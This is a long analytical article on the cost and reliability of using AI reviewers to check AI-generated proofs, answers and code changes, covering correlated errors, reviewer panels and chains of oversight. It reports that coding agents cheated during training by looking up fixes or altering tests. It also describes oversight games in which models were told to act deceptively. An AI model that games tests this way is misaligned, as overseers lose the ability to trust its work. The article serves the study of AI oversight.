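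The low rates are probably optimistic. The researchers chose the cut-off for rejecting a proof using the same proofs on which they reported the results. When they chose it using separate proofs, splitting the job let through 22% of the wrong proofs, and repeated verdicts let through all of them. The correct Putnam proofs were official solutions and the wrong ones came from models, so differences in style may also have helped the reviewer tell them apart. On research-level problems, with solutions from both people and models, splitting the job let through 42% of the wrong ones.

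The researchers also broke down the tokens used to check 200 solutions by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Splitting the job took an estimated 83,000 input tokens and 104,000 output tokens per solution, and 15% of the wrong solutions passed. If an input token is a fifth of the price of an output token, that is equivalent to about 120,000 output tokens. The researchers don't say how many tokens the proposers used, so λ is unknown. But if a reviewer token costs a tenth as much as a proposer token (d = 10), the check costs more than the solution whenever the proposer used fewer than about 12,000 tokens. With d = 80, the threshold falls to about 1,500.

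*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports token counts for both producing a solution and checking its reasoning step by step. The reviewer wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per problem, while one attempt at a solution took 5,284, so λ was about 8.5. Including the 71,628 tokens the reviewer read, at a fifth of the price of written tokens, raises λ to nearly 11. The system mixes different models, so these token counts are only a rough guide to its cost.

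### Measuring λ on one's own task

Counting only output tokens, λ ranges from 0.35 to 8.5 across these experiments. That range is too wide for a team to rely on a published value, but it can measure its own λ with a small trial.

1. Collect finished outputs from the proposer that will do the real work, and have someone label each one correct or wrong. The number of wrong outputs matters most. By the 3/n rule of thumb, a reviewer has to reject 30 out of 30 wrong outputs to show that its false acceptance rate is below about 10%. If one output in six is wrong, as with the Django patches, that takes about 180 outputs. A smaller trial can still help to choose between options. Iyengar used small labelled trials to plan how to spend a budget on MATH problems. The largest error in the predicted success rates averaged 11 points, but the chosen plans fell only half a point short of the best ones.

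2. Use billing records to add up everything the proposer spent on those outputs, including hidden reasoning and failed runs, in output-token equivalents.

3. Run the reviewer on every output at several levels of effort, with different numbers of repeats. Record the tokens it actually used, not the limits. Then divide the total for one round of checks by the proposer's total to get λ. Averaging the ratios for individual outputs can mislead. Suppose one output took 1,000 tokens to produce and 5,000 to check, and another took 99,000 to produce and 45,000 to check. The average of the two ratios is 2.7, but checking used only half as many tokens as producing.

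4. Measure the false acceptance and false rejection rates at each level. If the reviewer gives a score, choose the cut-off on one half of the outputs and measure the error rates on the other half.

5. Find the cheapest setting that meets both error limits, and calculate R = kλ/d for it, plus any fees. If no setting meets them, the team needs a different reviewer or a different way of checking.

6. Try spending the same money on the proposer. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) recommends comparing methods by the tokens and time they actually use, including every call to the reviewer, and adding a baseline in which the proposer simply gets a larger budget from the start. It also recommends counting how often a review replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, which an improvement in overall accuracy can hide.

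7. Repeat the measurement whenever the proposer changes. Iyengar compared programs from 17 models on one set of coding problems with fixed tests. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

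## Whether more checking can make up for a weaker reviewer

AI reviewers, like fixed tests, miss a larger share of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak one's. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model review solutions from all 15. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, even though the problem set was the same. Nearly every reviewer showed the same pattern in all three subjects.

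Weak models contradict themselves or make arithmetic errors, which a reviewer can spot without following the whole argument. A strong model that overlooks a case tends to build a consistent solution on top of the mistake. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface errors in the solutions, and it found fewer as the proposers got stronger.

A better reviewer helps on some problems. On problems of medium difficulty, reviewers that were better at solving the problems themselves judged solutions more accurately. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard problems in the other two subjects, it barely improved. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with the much stronger GPT-4o made little difference on the hardest problems or with the strongest proposers. In those cases, discarding the solutions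 a reviewer rejected raised the proposer's success rate by at most 10 percentage points with either model.

These are old models, and newer reviewers can still make a difference on very hard questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and let the reviewer challenge the proposer over several rounds. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as proposer and the small Flash-Lite as reviewer, accuracy was 6.6 percentage points higher for answers that passed than for the rest. With GPT-5.5-pro as reviewer, the gap was 17.3 points, but the average exchange took 14.3 rounds instead of 1.9.

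A reviewer can also make the results worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same exam, the answers that passed were right 15.2% of the time, 7.1 points less often than those that didn't pass. *Trust but Verify* attributes this to Haiku's lack of knowledge, which led it to challenge answers on subjects it knew a little about and accept the ones it couldn't assess at all. Repeating a review like that would tend to remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

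Sometimes the problem is only that the reviewer is too lenient with a stronger proposer. Iyengar compared the scores that 19 models gave to answers from a small and a large version of Llama-3.1. With one fixed cut-off for acceptance, 16 of the 19 passed more of the large model's wrong answers than of the small model's. With a separate cut-off for each proposer, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, which is about what chance would give. The large model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong, so a stricter cut-off for that model solved the problem. If a reviewer only answers yes or no, a team can run it several times and set the cut-off as the number of yeses required.

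### What repeated checks would buy if they were independent

Suppose a team accepts an output only if every check accepts it, and the checks make their mistakes independently. If one check accepts a wrong output with probability f, then k checks all accept it with probability fᵏ. To accept at most 1% of wrong outputs, a reviewer with f = 10% needs two checks (0.1² = 0.01). A reviewer with f = 40% needs six, because five would still accept 1.02%.

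Each check may also reject a correct output. The table uses an assumed false rejection rate of 10% per check. It gives R = kλ/d for checks twice as long as the proposer's work (λ = 2) and reviewer tokens at a tenth of the price (d = 10).

| False acceptance per check | Checks needed to reach 1% | Correct outputs accepted | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 81% | 0.4 |
| 32% | 5 | 59% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 6 | 53% | 1.2 |
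| 83% | 25 | 7% | 5.0 |

The rows for 32% and 83% use Qwen2.5-72B's error rates on the weak and strong proposers, respectively. Under these assumptions, a reliable verdict takes five times as much checking with the strong proposer, and the review discards almost all the correct work.

A team can run fewer checks by stopping at the first rejection. With a 40% false acceptance rate and a limit of six checks, a wrong output gets 1.7 checks on average and a correct one gets 4.7. But the proposer has to replace any rejected correct outputs. If only 53% of correct outputs pass, it must produce nearly two for each one the team can use.

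When there is no second attempt, a correct solution that the reviewer rejects is lost. Iyengar examined a coding agent's attempts at real software issues, along with an AI reviewer's estimate of whether each patch worked. Without review, a single attempt resolved 32.5% of the issues. Discarding patches that the reviewer rated below 0.5 would have lowered the figure to 25.1%.

Allowing a few rejections gives a better balance between catching wrong outputs and keeping correct ones. With the same 40% and 10% error rates, requiring nine yeses out of eleven checks would accept 0.6% of the wrong outputs and 91% of the correct ones. This takes almost twice as many checks as the unanimous rule, so R rises to 2.2. A simple majority rule would need about 130 checks to accept only 1% of the wrong outputs, and it could never do so with a reviewer that accepts more than half of them on each check.

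Experiments support a stricter rule than a majority vote. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (2025), Huang, Tang and colleagues found that rejecting a competition proof as soon as any check reported an error kept working better as they added checks, while a majority vote barely improved. Each check had only a modest chance of noticing an error, so the checks that missed it outvoted those that caught it. In their best method, the reviewer reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini as reviewer, this lowered the false acceptance rate from about 32% to 16% and raised the false rejection rate from 8% to 14%.

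Rejecting work on a single objection makes sense only if the objections are usually sound. For each of several reviewers, Huang and colleagues read 20 cases in which the reviewer had rejected a proof that human graders marked correct. Nine of GPT-5's objections pointed out serious errors that the graders had missed, nine were minor, and two were groundless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of the 20 were groundless. Weak reviewers most need repeated checks, but they also reject the most correct work when a single objection is enough.

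### Errors that fool the reviewer every time

Repeated checks of the same output by the same model are unlikely to be independent. A shared blind spot is an error that fools the reviewer, or several reviewers, on every check. If 15% of wrong outputs contain such an error, the false acceptance rate can't fall below 15%, so a team that needs a 1% rate can't reach it with this reviewer, however many checks it runs.

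Checking each output only once doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose reviewers A and B both accept 40% of wrong outputs on a single check. With A, every wrong output has a 40% chance of passing each check. With B, 15% of wrong outputs always pass, and the rest each have a 29% chance of passing each check.

| Checks that must all accept | False acceptance, A | False acceptance, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
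| 2 | 16% | 22% |
| 3 | 6% | 17% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 15% |

If 167 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, as with the Django patches, and each check wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs, then about 443 correct outputs and most likely no wrong ones pass six checks by A. Six checks by B let through the same number of correct outputs but also 25 wrong ones, so about one in 19 accepted outputs is wrong.

Most errors probably fall between these extremes, fooling a reviewer often but not always. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models this case by giving each wrong output its own chance of passing a check. The wrong outputs that survive the early checks are mostly those likely to pass again, so each further check removes a smaller share of them. In one example, half the outputs are wrong, a check accepts 30% of those on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong output have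 a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the outputs that pass five checks would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times as many. After ten checks, 1.8% are wrong, about 3,000 times as many as with independent checks.

Correct outputs also vary in how often they pass, and this can make extra checks harmful. A reviewer may keep objecting to correct code because its style is unusual. Han shows that if correct outputs that pass almost every time are rarer than wrong ones that do, adding checks eventually raises the share of accepted work that is wrong, even if the first check lowers it. Han tested the theory only on simulated data.

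The benefit of repeating checks on real outputs does level off. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 scores per output instead of using one raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging reduces random variation between checks, but an error that every check makes remains. The whole-proof verdicts in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* levelled off in the same way.

Many AI reviewers seem to overlook missing material. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) deleted a required step from worked solutions and asked judges of several sizes whether the answer followed. The judges accepted between 78% and 99% of these solutions. The largest, with 26 billion parameters, accepted 95.3%, more than a judge with about 2 billion did. It could still detect some errors, flagging 29.3% of the solutions that contained an invented fact and only 2.0% of the intact ones.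 Missing steps are harder to notice because a judge has to reconstruct the argument, whereas an invented fact appears in the text. The same weakness could explain why Guo and colleagues' smallest reviewer passed all nine incomplete patches. The judges had no explicit instruction to look for missing steps, and adding one would be easy to try.

A team can look for blind spots in its own reviewer by checking the same wrong outputs repeatedly. If the reviewer accepts 40% of wrong outputs, two independent checks should both accept 16% of them, and a higher figure means that the checks share errors. Two checks of each output are enough in theory, but telling reviewer A's 16% from reviewer B's 22% takes hundreds of wrong outputs. Checking 30 wrong outputs eight times each is much more informative. Reviewer A would almost certainly reject every one at least once, while about four or five would get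 past reviewer B all eight times. Han points out that the outputs have to be the proposer's own mistakes, because a reviewer may easily catch planted errors and still miss the proposer's. Eight checks can't separate an error that always passes from one that passes 95% of the time, but that matters less in practice, since the second would still get through six checks about three times in four.

### A ceiling on the quality of accepted work

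Trying again with a new output doesn't get around a reviewer's blind spots either. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the tests. They used the ordinary tests from two sets of short programming problems as the reviewer, and a much larger set of tests to find out which programs were correct. However many programs a model writes, its success rate can't exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct. For several weaker models, that ceiling was below GPT-4o's success rate with a single attempt.

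Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit on attempts was often low, even when attempts cost nothing. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong program that passed as a loss. When the loss was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they show. Models solve easy problems within the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When the loss was large enough, it was best not to use the weak model at all.

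Iyengar turned this ceiling into a formula. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, τ the share of correct outputs the reviewer accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. The reviewer accepts it, right or wrong, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). If the proposer makes N attempts and the team picks one of the accepted outputs at random, the chance of ending up with a correct one is

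**(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)**

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and more attempts cannot raise the result above it. Suppose a proposer is right 30% of the time, and the reviewer accepts 90% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. The success rate is 27% with one attempt and 47% with four, and its limit is 49%. If repeated checks cut false acceptance to a floor of 15% and left τ unchanged, the limit would rise to 72%.

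The ceiling depends on the proposer as well as the reviewer, which explains two results that seem to conflict. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass the tests are wrong more often when a weaker model wrote them. Iyengar found that the tests catch a smaller share of a stronger model's wrong programs. For example, if a weak model gets 200 of 1,000 programs right and the tests pass 5% of the wrong ones, 40 of the 240 passing programs are wrong, or about 17%. If a strong model gets 900 right and the tests pass 30% of the wrong ones, 30 of the 930 passing programs are wrong, or about 3%. The strong model's errors are harder to catch, but there are so few of them that the accepted work is better. A team that only cares about the average quality of accepted work may therefore need less checking after an upgrade. If one undetected error could do serious harm, the false acceptance rate,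 meaning the share of wrong programs that pass, is a better guide.

Adding more judgments can make accepted work worse. Iyengar shows that a majority vote of k judgments does so, compared with a single judgment, if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This happened on 500 MATH problems, with each judgment made by one of eight AI judges picked at random. Going from one judgment to nine raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03.

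The vote failed because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote almost always repeats an error that most judges make. The vote did little harm, since the ceiling fell on 61% of the problems but hardly changed on average. Its main drawback was the wasted effort of collecting eight judgments. Requiring all eight judges to agree would have stopped the wrong answers that only six or seven accepted, but it would also have rejected more correct ones.

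On GPQA's science questions, the same judges' disagreements were more useful. Nine judgments cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. With 64 candidate answers to each question, the selected answer was right 4.8 percentage points more often. Nobody could have predicted either result from the judges alone, so the benefit of extra judges has to be measured on the actual work.

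### Combining different reviewers

Reviewers from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses, 400 times. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula for the effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation, gives 1.4 for these three.

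Adding much weaker models brought in more independent evidence than adding strong ones did. The correlation was 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 between different versions of Gemini, but only 0.07 between a strong model and a small open one. A panel of six strong and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six strong ones alone. Yet the majority vote of all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of questions, the mixed panel was right more often, by 71.3% to 68.0%. A simple vote gives weak and strong models equal weight, which can cancel out the benefit of the extra evidence.

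*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. By the same formula, the panel was worth about two independent judges, and it did no better than its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. Some of those 51 may not be real mistakes, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed.

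The best evidence for weak reviewers comes from a system called Weaver. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2026), Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question, then scored the answers with 33 open models of at most 72 billion parameters. Weaver drops the worst reviewers and gives more weight to the accurate ones. It estimates each reviewer's accuracy mostly from how often that reviewer agrees with the others, so it needs correct answers for only 1% of the questions.

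| Way of choosing an answer | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average ten highly ranked scoring models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote over 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect reviewer | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about four fifths of the gap between voting and a perfect reviewer, and it beat a single attempt by OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model that scored 86.7%. Averaging ten scores without weights did worse than voting, so the weights matter. The method assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct. Other studies have found this assumption false, but it evidently held well enough for the weights to be useful. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also saw the gains shrink as they added reviewers, which they attributed to shared errors on hard questions.

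Together, these reviewers used about 20 times as much compute as the proposer (R of about 20). Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a single reviewer with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. It used about 0.03% as much compute as the full set of reviewers and added 0.57% to the compute needed to produce the answers (R of about 0.006). The imitator kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy on questions it hadn't seen from the same benchmark. A team with a large volume of similar work could therefore run the full set once to train an imitator, then use the imitator for the rest. This result doesn't show whether the imitator would still work with a different proposer or a new kind of task.

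Like Montgomery and colleagues' scorer, Weaver only had to pick one answer from many, so its success rate doesn't show how many wrong answers it would accept if it judged each one separately. Weaver may also be less reliable on other questions. When Iyengar applied Weaver's published scores to a larger set of GPQA questions, with answers from the older Llama 3.1 70B, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time. Picking an answer that a single judge had accepted was right more often, 46% to 49% of the time.

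### Chains of reviewers

When the gap between reviewer and proposer is too wide, a team could try to cross it in steps. A trusted model reviews a slightly stronger one, which reviews a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the proposer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well this would work. They had models of different ability play four games in which one side tries to do something it shouldn't and the other tries to stop it. They fitted lines relating skill in each role to general ability, then used them to predict the results for wider gaps.

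They measured general ability on the Elo scale from chess. A lead of 400 points means the stronger player should win about ten times out of eleven. At that gap, even with the best number of steps, oversight succeeded between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three of the games. It succeeded 51.7% of the time in the fourth, a two-sided debate where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The predicted success rates generally fell as the gap widened further.

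Every step in a chain has to succeed, so a chain of ten steps that each work 95% of the time would succeed only about 60% of the time. Adding steps is worthwhile if narrowing the gap at each step makes that step much safer. In the games where reviewers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, the best number of steps grew with the overall gap. When the side under review had the advantage even against an equally able reviewer, one step was best.

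The figures are rough because they extrapolate from simple games in which the researchers told models to be deceptive. They also rest on the same assumption as the calculation for repeated checks, that failures at different steps are independent. If the models in a chain share a blind spot, the same error could pass all of them, and a longer chain would require more work without making that error easier to catch.

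## Reviewing long code changes

Most of the answers in these experiments were short, and the reviewer could see everything it needed to check them. A change to a large program is harder to check because its effects depend on code outside the change. Suppose a coding agent edits a search function so that it returns nothing, instead of an empty list, when it finds no matches. The two-line edit looks harmless, but 40 other parts of the program call this function, and any of them that counts the matches will now crash. To find out whether the edit is safe, the reviewer has to check all 40 callers, although the proposer only had to read one function to make it.

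Companies that promote review tools say that review is already delaying developers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer at the company grew 200% in a year. Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for the maker of a coding tool with a built-in AI reviewer, cite data from over 10,000 developers in which review time per change rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

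### What the reviewer has to read

A reviewer with access to all the files in a project's repository works in steps. It opens or searches a file, reads the result and decides where to look next. *FlowPlan* (2026) explains that every step sends the model the whole conversation so far, so the token count grows with both the number of steps and the amount of text carried along. If a reviewer takes 20 steps and each adds 3,000 tokens, it reads 60,000 tokens of new text but processes 630,000 in all.

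Storing the repeated text lowers the cost but not the number of tokens processed. At Haiku 4.5's prices, those 630,000 tokens would cost as much as about 23,000 output tokens, instead of 126,000. If the proposer used the equivalent of 5,000 output tokens on a two-line edit, λ would still be almost 5, without counting the reviewer's output.

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) measured the tokens used to review and fix 465 agent-written changes from 246 public repositories. Four agents reviewed each change, covering security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth fixed what they found. The researchers ran this procedure with three models. Doubling the number of changed lines was associated with 25% to 51% more tokens, depending on the model. At that rate, a change a tenth as long would still use about a quarter to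 a half as many tokens.

For the same number of changed lines, the agents also used 6% to 13% more tokens when the files containing those lines were twice as long in total, though for one of the three models this could be chance. The agents could read at most 500 lines at a time, so they needed at least five calls to read a file of 2,146 lines in full, the median length for the lowest-quality code in the sample. The median file of high-quality code had 128 lines and took one call.

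The study tested a code-quality score sold by CodeScene, where one of the researchers works. Each extra point on the ten-point scale was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, but the association disappeared once the researchers controlled for file size. Raising the score is therefore unlikely to save many tokens in reviews unless the files also get shorter.

Reading a single unusual file can take more tokens than the rest of a review. Programs often include machine-generated files in which one line runs to millions of characters. Before the researchers limited how much text a tool could return, one review agent used 1.8 million input tokens on a single change, 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount.

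### The change alone or the whole repository

Giving the reviewer only the changed lines avoids most of this reading. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI compared this with also giving the reviewer the repository and the ability to run code. People judged the reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With both the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

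Extra text can also make a reviewer worse. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared eight models' comments on 100 code changes with those of the human reviewers. Given the changed lines and a short summary, no model found more than 31% of the problems the human reviewers had raised. All eight models scored lower when Kumar added related code and test outlines, even though this lengthened the prompt only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.19 to 0.12 on a scale that rewards problems found and penalises invented ones. *AACR-Bench* (2026) identifies irrelevant retrieved code as a significant cause of wrong review comments.

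A program chose the text that Kumar's models received, and the models couldn't look up anything else or run the code. OpenAI's reviewer could find the file it needed to check a suspected problem. That difference probably explains the opposite results, though the models and the scoring also differed. Giving the reviewer more code is therefore a poor substitute for letting it search, even though searching takes many more steps. A reviewer that reads only the changed lines can also miss problems. Kumar gives two inconsistent breakdowns of where the problems were, but in both, about a third or more of the changes had a problem that those lines alone didn't reveal.

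A reviewer that can run code doesn't always do so. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 ran no tests in 23 of the 90 reviews in Shen and colleagues' experiment, and Sonnet 5.5 ran none in 34. The reviewers accepted the patch every time they gave a verdict without reasoning first. In 216 of 232 rejections, they gave either a specific input and its result or a command they had run and its output. A team can check that kind of evidence with little effort, which it can't do when a reviewer accepts a patch without giving any.

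### Tests as partial checks

Running a project's existing tests uses almost no tokens, and the result doesn't depend on how capable the reviewer is. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A formal proof could cover every input if someone had written down exactly what the program must do.

The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models make this the centre of a broader argument. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, says that producing complex code has become easy for AI agents and that checking it reliably is now the harder problem. In its view, every check is a stand-in for what the user wanted, and users often can't say what they wanted until they see a result that lacks it. A good check would be cheap enough to run at scale, faithful to the user's intent, and hard to fool. The team argues that most existing checks have only two of these properties:

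- Tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but they capture little of the intent.
- AI judges are cheap and capture more of it, but a model that keeps improving learns to exploit them.
- Human experts capture the intent and are hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them.

The tests may also need checking. The team built an AI judge to determine whether the tests for a coding task matched the task's instructions. The judge explored the code and took 24 to 37 steps on average, depending on its set-up. Even when it could see the correct patch, it scored only 81% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Some tests had nothing to do with the task, and others required the program to reproduce a typo.

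Agents can also pass a test without doing the work. During training, some of the team's agents looked up the original fix online or changed the tests. On three benchmarks, 28.6% of attempts reached a solution by cheating. After the team added its quality judge and began monitoring the agents, that share fell to 0.6%, and the share of tasks solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The final code often doesn't show how an agent arrived at it, so a reviewer checking for such cheating also has to read the record of the agent's steps, which can be much longer than the change.

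These experiments support the claim that a fixed check becomes less reliable as agents improve. The team measured how well the checks worked for training but didn't compare the compute needed to check a change with the compute needed to write it, so the experiments don't show that checking takes more.

A more thorough search also achieves less when the intent of a change is unclear. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, Shen and colleagues' reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, they described the defect that made the patch wrong but decided that it didn't matter. They may have been right, since the issue often didn't ask for the behaviour that the test required. Clearer requirements would help those reviews more than a larger budget would.

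### OpenAI's budget experiment

Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code can take much less compute than writing it. Writing a correct change often requires a broad search, but a reviewer may need only one good guess and a test to prove a change wrong. To measure the difference, they collected problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier AI reviewer had pointed out and people had confirmed. They had GPT-5.1-Codex review the same changes with different limits on its reasoning and measured its recall, the share of the known problems it found.

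The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. Larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. The account doesn't include figures for the share or the fraction, so it doesn't give a value for R.

The reviewer found fewer of the known problems in code written by Codex than in code written by people. This was true at every budget, and recall fell faster on the AI-written code as the budget shrank. A team that sets its review budget using human-written changes could therefore set it too low for AI-written ones.

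Testing the reviewer on known problems may make it look better than it is. Suppose the code contained 100 serious faults and the earlier reviewer had caught 60. A new reviewer that found 54 of those 60 would have a measured recall of 90%, but if it missed the other 40, its true recall would be 54%. The faults that the earlier reviewer missed are likely to be the hardest to find. When a larger budget led the reviewer to report something new, the experiment provided no way to check whether it was right.

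The code generator and the reviewer were also the same model, so d was 1 and the experiment did not test a weaker reviewer. The result shows that some faults can be found with little effort, but finding some faults is much easier than certifying that a change has none.

OpenAI also reported results from everyday use of its reviewer, which by October 2025 was checking more than 100,000 outside changes a day. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors edited the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about as effective on both. These percentages are only indirect evidence of the reviewer's accuracy, though, since an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. The other 64% of the AI-written changes weren't necessarily correct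 just because the reviewer didn't comment on them.

The team deliberately gave up some recall to avoid annoying developers, who stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. It wanted comments with the highest expected value:

**value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

Suppose a real fault would cost $200 to fix later, a developer spends $10 worth of time checking each comment, and a false alarm costs another $30. A comment is worth making if it has at least a 17% chance of being right. If the fault would cost only $15, the chance has to be at least 89%. A correct remark about style that saves $5 is never worth making, because checking it costs $10.

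Less certain faults are worth raising when another AI system reads the comments. If the proposer can check a comment for 20 cents and a false alarm costs another 30, even the $15 fault is worth mentioning at a 3% chance of being right. Trębacz and colleagues accept a similar trade when they use a reviewer to train code-writing models, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there than avoiding false alarms. The formula doesn't account for faults that the reviewer never mentions. A reviewer tuned with it can be pleasant to work with and still have a high false acceptance rate, so the formula is a poor way to tune a reviewer that decides alone whether to accept a change.

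### What a review costs

Prices for AI code review differ by a factor of several thousand. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation puts the average review at $15 to $25. Several agents work in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem, and another step checks each suspected problem against what the code does. The price rises with the size of the change, the complexity of the codebase and the number of suspected problems. A team that requests a review after every update to a change pays each time.

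Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built a system with up to seven specialised reviewers. According to ZenML's *AI-Orchestrated Code Review System at Scale* (2026), each review cost $1.19 on average. In its first month the system ran 131,000 reviews on 48,000 changes, or about 2.7 reviews and $3.25 per change. Shen and colleagues' reviews of Django patches cost far less.

The last column of the table shows how many output tokens the same money buys from Claude Fable 5.2, at $40 per million. If a Fable 5.2 proposer used fewer output tokens than that on the change, R is above 1.

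| Review | Average price | Equivalent in Fable 5.2 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 at high effort, one Django patch | $0.008 | 200 |
| Opus 5.5 at high effort, one Django patch | $0.12 | 3,000 |
| Cloudflare's system | $1.19 | 30,000 |
| Anthropic's Code Review | $15–25 | 375,000–625,000 |

The prices don't show which review is the best value, because the changes differ and only Shen and colleagues report error rates. The actual R is also unknown, because none of these sources gives the cost of writing the changes. An agent that works for hours on a change could easily use more than 600,000 tokens, but one that fixes a small bug probably won't.

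*Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) measured writing and reviewing in the same system. The study used ChatDev, which simulates a software company with AI agents in different roles, to write 30 small programs with GPT-5. On average, review took 59.4% of the tokens and initial coding took 8.6%, a ratio of about seven. If an input token counts as a fifth of an output token, the ratio falls to about four, because reviewing involves much more reading. The review stage also included rewriting the code in response to comments, so neither ratio is a true R. In Gullstrand Heander and colleagues' study, which counted reviewing and rewriting separately, finding problems took about 85% of the tokens and fixing them took the rest.

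Asking the proposer to check its own work takes much less compute. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared 17 ways of building checks into coding agents, using seven models. Instructions at the start and reminders along the way brought modest gains on average, and the agents used 75% to 100% as many output tokens as they did without them. The comparison also supports using extra compute on a separate review to improve results.

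### Using a cheaper reviewer

Shen and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest comparison between a small reviewer and a large one on real code. Haiku at high effort typically wrote about 7,100 tokens per review, three times as many as Opus at medium effort, but still cost only 8% as much. Haiku rejected 27 of the 55 wrong patches and four of the 35 correct ones, while Opus rejected 29 wrong patches and two correct ones. The sample is too small to tell which reviewer is more accurate.

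Raising effort from medium to high was also more cost-effective with Haiku than with Opus. It cost about 5 cents for each additional wrong patch Haiku caught, while Opus caught only one more, for $2.30.

Each model caught some wrong patches that the other missed. Both rejected 22 of the 55 wrong patches, Haiku alone rejected another five, and Opus alone rejected another seven. A team that required both models to accept a patch would have let through 21 of the 55, or 38%, compared with 47% for Opus alone at medium effort, and the second review would have cost less than a cent. Running Opus again would probably have helped little, since no verdict changed when the researchers repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews.

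This is still not a clean test of a weak reviewer against a strong proposer. The patches came from a mixture of public agents, some of which may have been weaker than Haiku. Opus could also recall many of the official Django fixes from training, though that didn't seem to help. At every level of effort, it accepted more wrong patches on the issues whose fix it could fully reproduce from memory than on the others. Results on a company's private code could be better or worse.

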